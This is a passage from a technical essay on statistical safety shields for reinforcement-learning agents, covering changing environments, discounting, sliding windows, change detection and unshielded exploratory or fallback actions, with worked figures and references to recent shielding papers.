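A Bayesian can state the assumption that each state has a single slip rate more openly, by using a hierarchical prior that lets the rate vary within a state. A frequentist can test the assumption more easily, by splitting the crossings by side, time of day or preceding state and comparing the groups without a prior for how much they might differ. If valid confidence sets for two groups don't overlap, the shield should not merge the groups. Neither approach can detect a difference in a variable that was not recorded.

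### Environments that change

Suppose the ramp's slip rate is 1 percent for 1,000 crossings, then jumps to 10 percent when the coating wears off. If the shield keeps all its counts, its 95 percent upper limit after 100 more crossings is typically about 2.6 percent. The limit doesn't rise above 5 percent until roughly 500 crossings after the change. A uniform prior gives nearly the same figures. A confidence sequence doesn't help, because it holds at every sample size but still assumes a fixed slip rate. Conformal calibration has the same weakness, since the old and new examples are no longer exchangeable.

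One remedy is **discounting**, in which the shield multiplies its old counts by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new result. A factor of 0.99 limits the total count to 100 trials. A factor of 0.98 limits it to 50, so a shield that needs 59 clean trials could never permit the crossing. The cap on prior strengths that Suilen and colleagues used in their changing environment has a similar effect. Discounted counts don't follow a binomial distribution, so the usual posterior and the Clopper-Pearson limit are no longer exact.

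A **window** keeps only the last *w* trials. Its guarantee is easier to state if the designer can limit how fast the environment changes. If the slip rate changes by at most *d* per crossing, the average rate in the window differs from the rate on the next crossing by at most *d*(*w* + 1)/2. After *w* clean trials, the upper limit for the next crossing is therefore

$$1-\delta^{1/w} + \frac{d\,(w+1)}{2}.$$

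A limit of 5 percent takes 59 clean trials on an unchanging ramp, 63 with *d* at 0.01 percentage points, and 98 with *d* at 0.04 points. Above about 0.042 points, no number of clean trials is enough, because each extra trial adds more uncertainty through possible change than it removes. The slip rate can also change while the shield blocks the crossing, so the designer has to allow for elapsed time as well as the number of crossings.

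This limit holds for a window fixed in advance, but not for all the windows in a long run at once. If every crossing of a ramp has a 6 percent chance of a slip, the first streak of 59 crossings without a slip will be complete after about 625 crossings on average, and a shield with a sliding window will then permit the ramp.

**Change detection** keeps all the data until there is evidence of a change, then starts again. For the worn ramp, a common detector keeps a score that rises by 2.3 with each slip, falls by 0.095 with each clean crossing and never drops below zero. Each step is the logarithm of the result's probability at a 10 percent slip rate divided by its probability at a 1 percent rate. If the alarm is set at 9.2, false alarms on an unchanged ramp are at least 10,000 crossings apart on average. After the change, the alarm takes roughly 65 crossings, including six or seven slips.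 That is far fewer than 500 crossings, but the detector is tuned to exactly this change and can detect it only after slips have occurred.

Some recent shields instead allow only certain kinds of change. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that starts with loose bounds on unknown parameters and tightens them as the agent gathers information. The environment may change between episodes if it stays within the family for which the designer proved the shield safe. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents a shield that infers hidden properties of the environment while running. Training the inference requires an existing dataset, and the theory concerns the policy's average cost rate, which gives a weaker guarantee than a limit on the risk of each episode. The shield in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification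 Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a logical description of the environment instead of probabilities. If the environment violates that description, the method repairs the description and computes a new shield.

A Bayesian can state the assumption most fully, as a probability model of change. For example, the model could include a 1 in 1,000 chance before each crossing that the ramp gets a new slip rate, drawn from the uniform prior. The predicted risk of the next crossing then never falls below 0.05 percent, no matter how many crossings have passed without a slip. Frequentist detectors are better suited to testing whether the environment has changed, because their false-alarm rate does not depend on a prior for when changes occur. Both approaches can detect only past changes, so neither can rule out that the ramp will be worn for the first time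 at the next crossing.

### Actions outside the shield

Even if the states are right and the environment is fixed, the guarantee covers only actions that pass the shield's test. In Brorholt and colleagues' system, 5 percent of steps are unshielded. If those steps cause harm 10 percent of the time, they alone give an episode of 100 steps about a 39 percent chance of harm, whatever θ is.

Tappler and colleagues let the agent explore at random only among actions that their shield permits. This gives limited protection during training because the shield assumes that an untried action leaves the agent's safety unchanged, so it permits actions about which it has no data. For use after training, they propose assuming instead that an untried action causes a violation. They don't assume this during training because it would prevent exploration.

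The violation budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can bring exploration inside the bound, because their shield limits how likely the agent is to choose each action. Suppose the agent has a budget of 5 percent and can choose between a careful action with a worst-case risk of 1 percent and an untried one with a worst-case risk of 100 percent. It may choose the untried action with a probability of up to 4 percent. At that rate, if the choice comes up once per episode, the first trial takes about 25 episodes on average. If the results are good, the worst-case risk falls and the agent can try the action more often.

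Fallback rules create a similar gap. If the safest action has a worst-case risk of 12 percent and the fallback margin is one percentage point, the bound for a permitted action is 13 percent, even if θ is 5 percent. The shield could report this higher figure whenever it uses the fallback. Like Jansen and colleagues, Tappler and colleagues use a relative test throughout, and they set the cutoff at 95 percent of the best available probability of staying safe. Their shield therefore needs no fallback, but it doesn't enforce an absolute limit on risk.

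In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) present an agent that, with probability at least 1 − δ, never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. This guarantee requires the designer to supply a set of actions known to be safe, a minimum transition probability $p_{\min}$, and a measure of how similar different actions are. An agent that has to cross a high tightrope can practise on a similar rope near the ground. Before it takes a new action, it must know a safe way back, and every step on the way back must closely resemble something it can practise safely. The total difference in outcome probabilities between a step and its practice version may be at most a quarter of $p_{\min}$, so any outcome that is possible on the high rope must also be possible on the practice rope. The agent cannot check this similarity by trying the high rope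 first, so the guarantee depends on the designer's judgement.

Both kinds of guarantee assume that every action passed the shield's test. This is the easiest of these assumptions to check, because the shield can log each exploratory or fallback step. Bayesians and frequentists can state and test it equally well, but for an untried action, a frequentist needs further assumptions to put the risk below 100 percent, whereas a Bayesian can rely on the prior.
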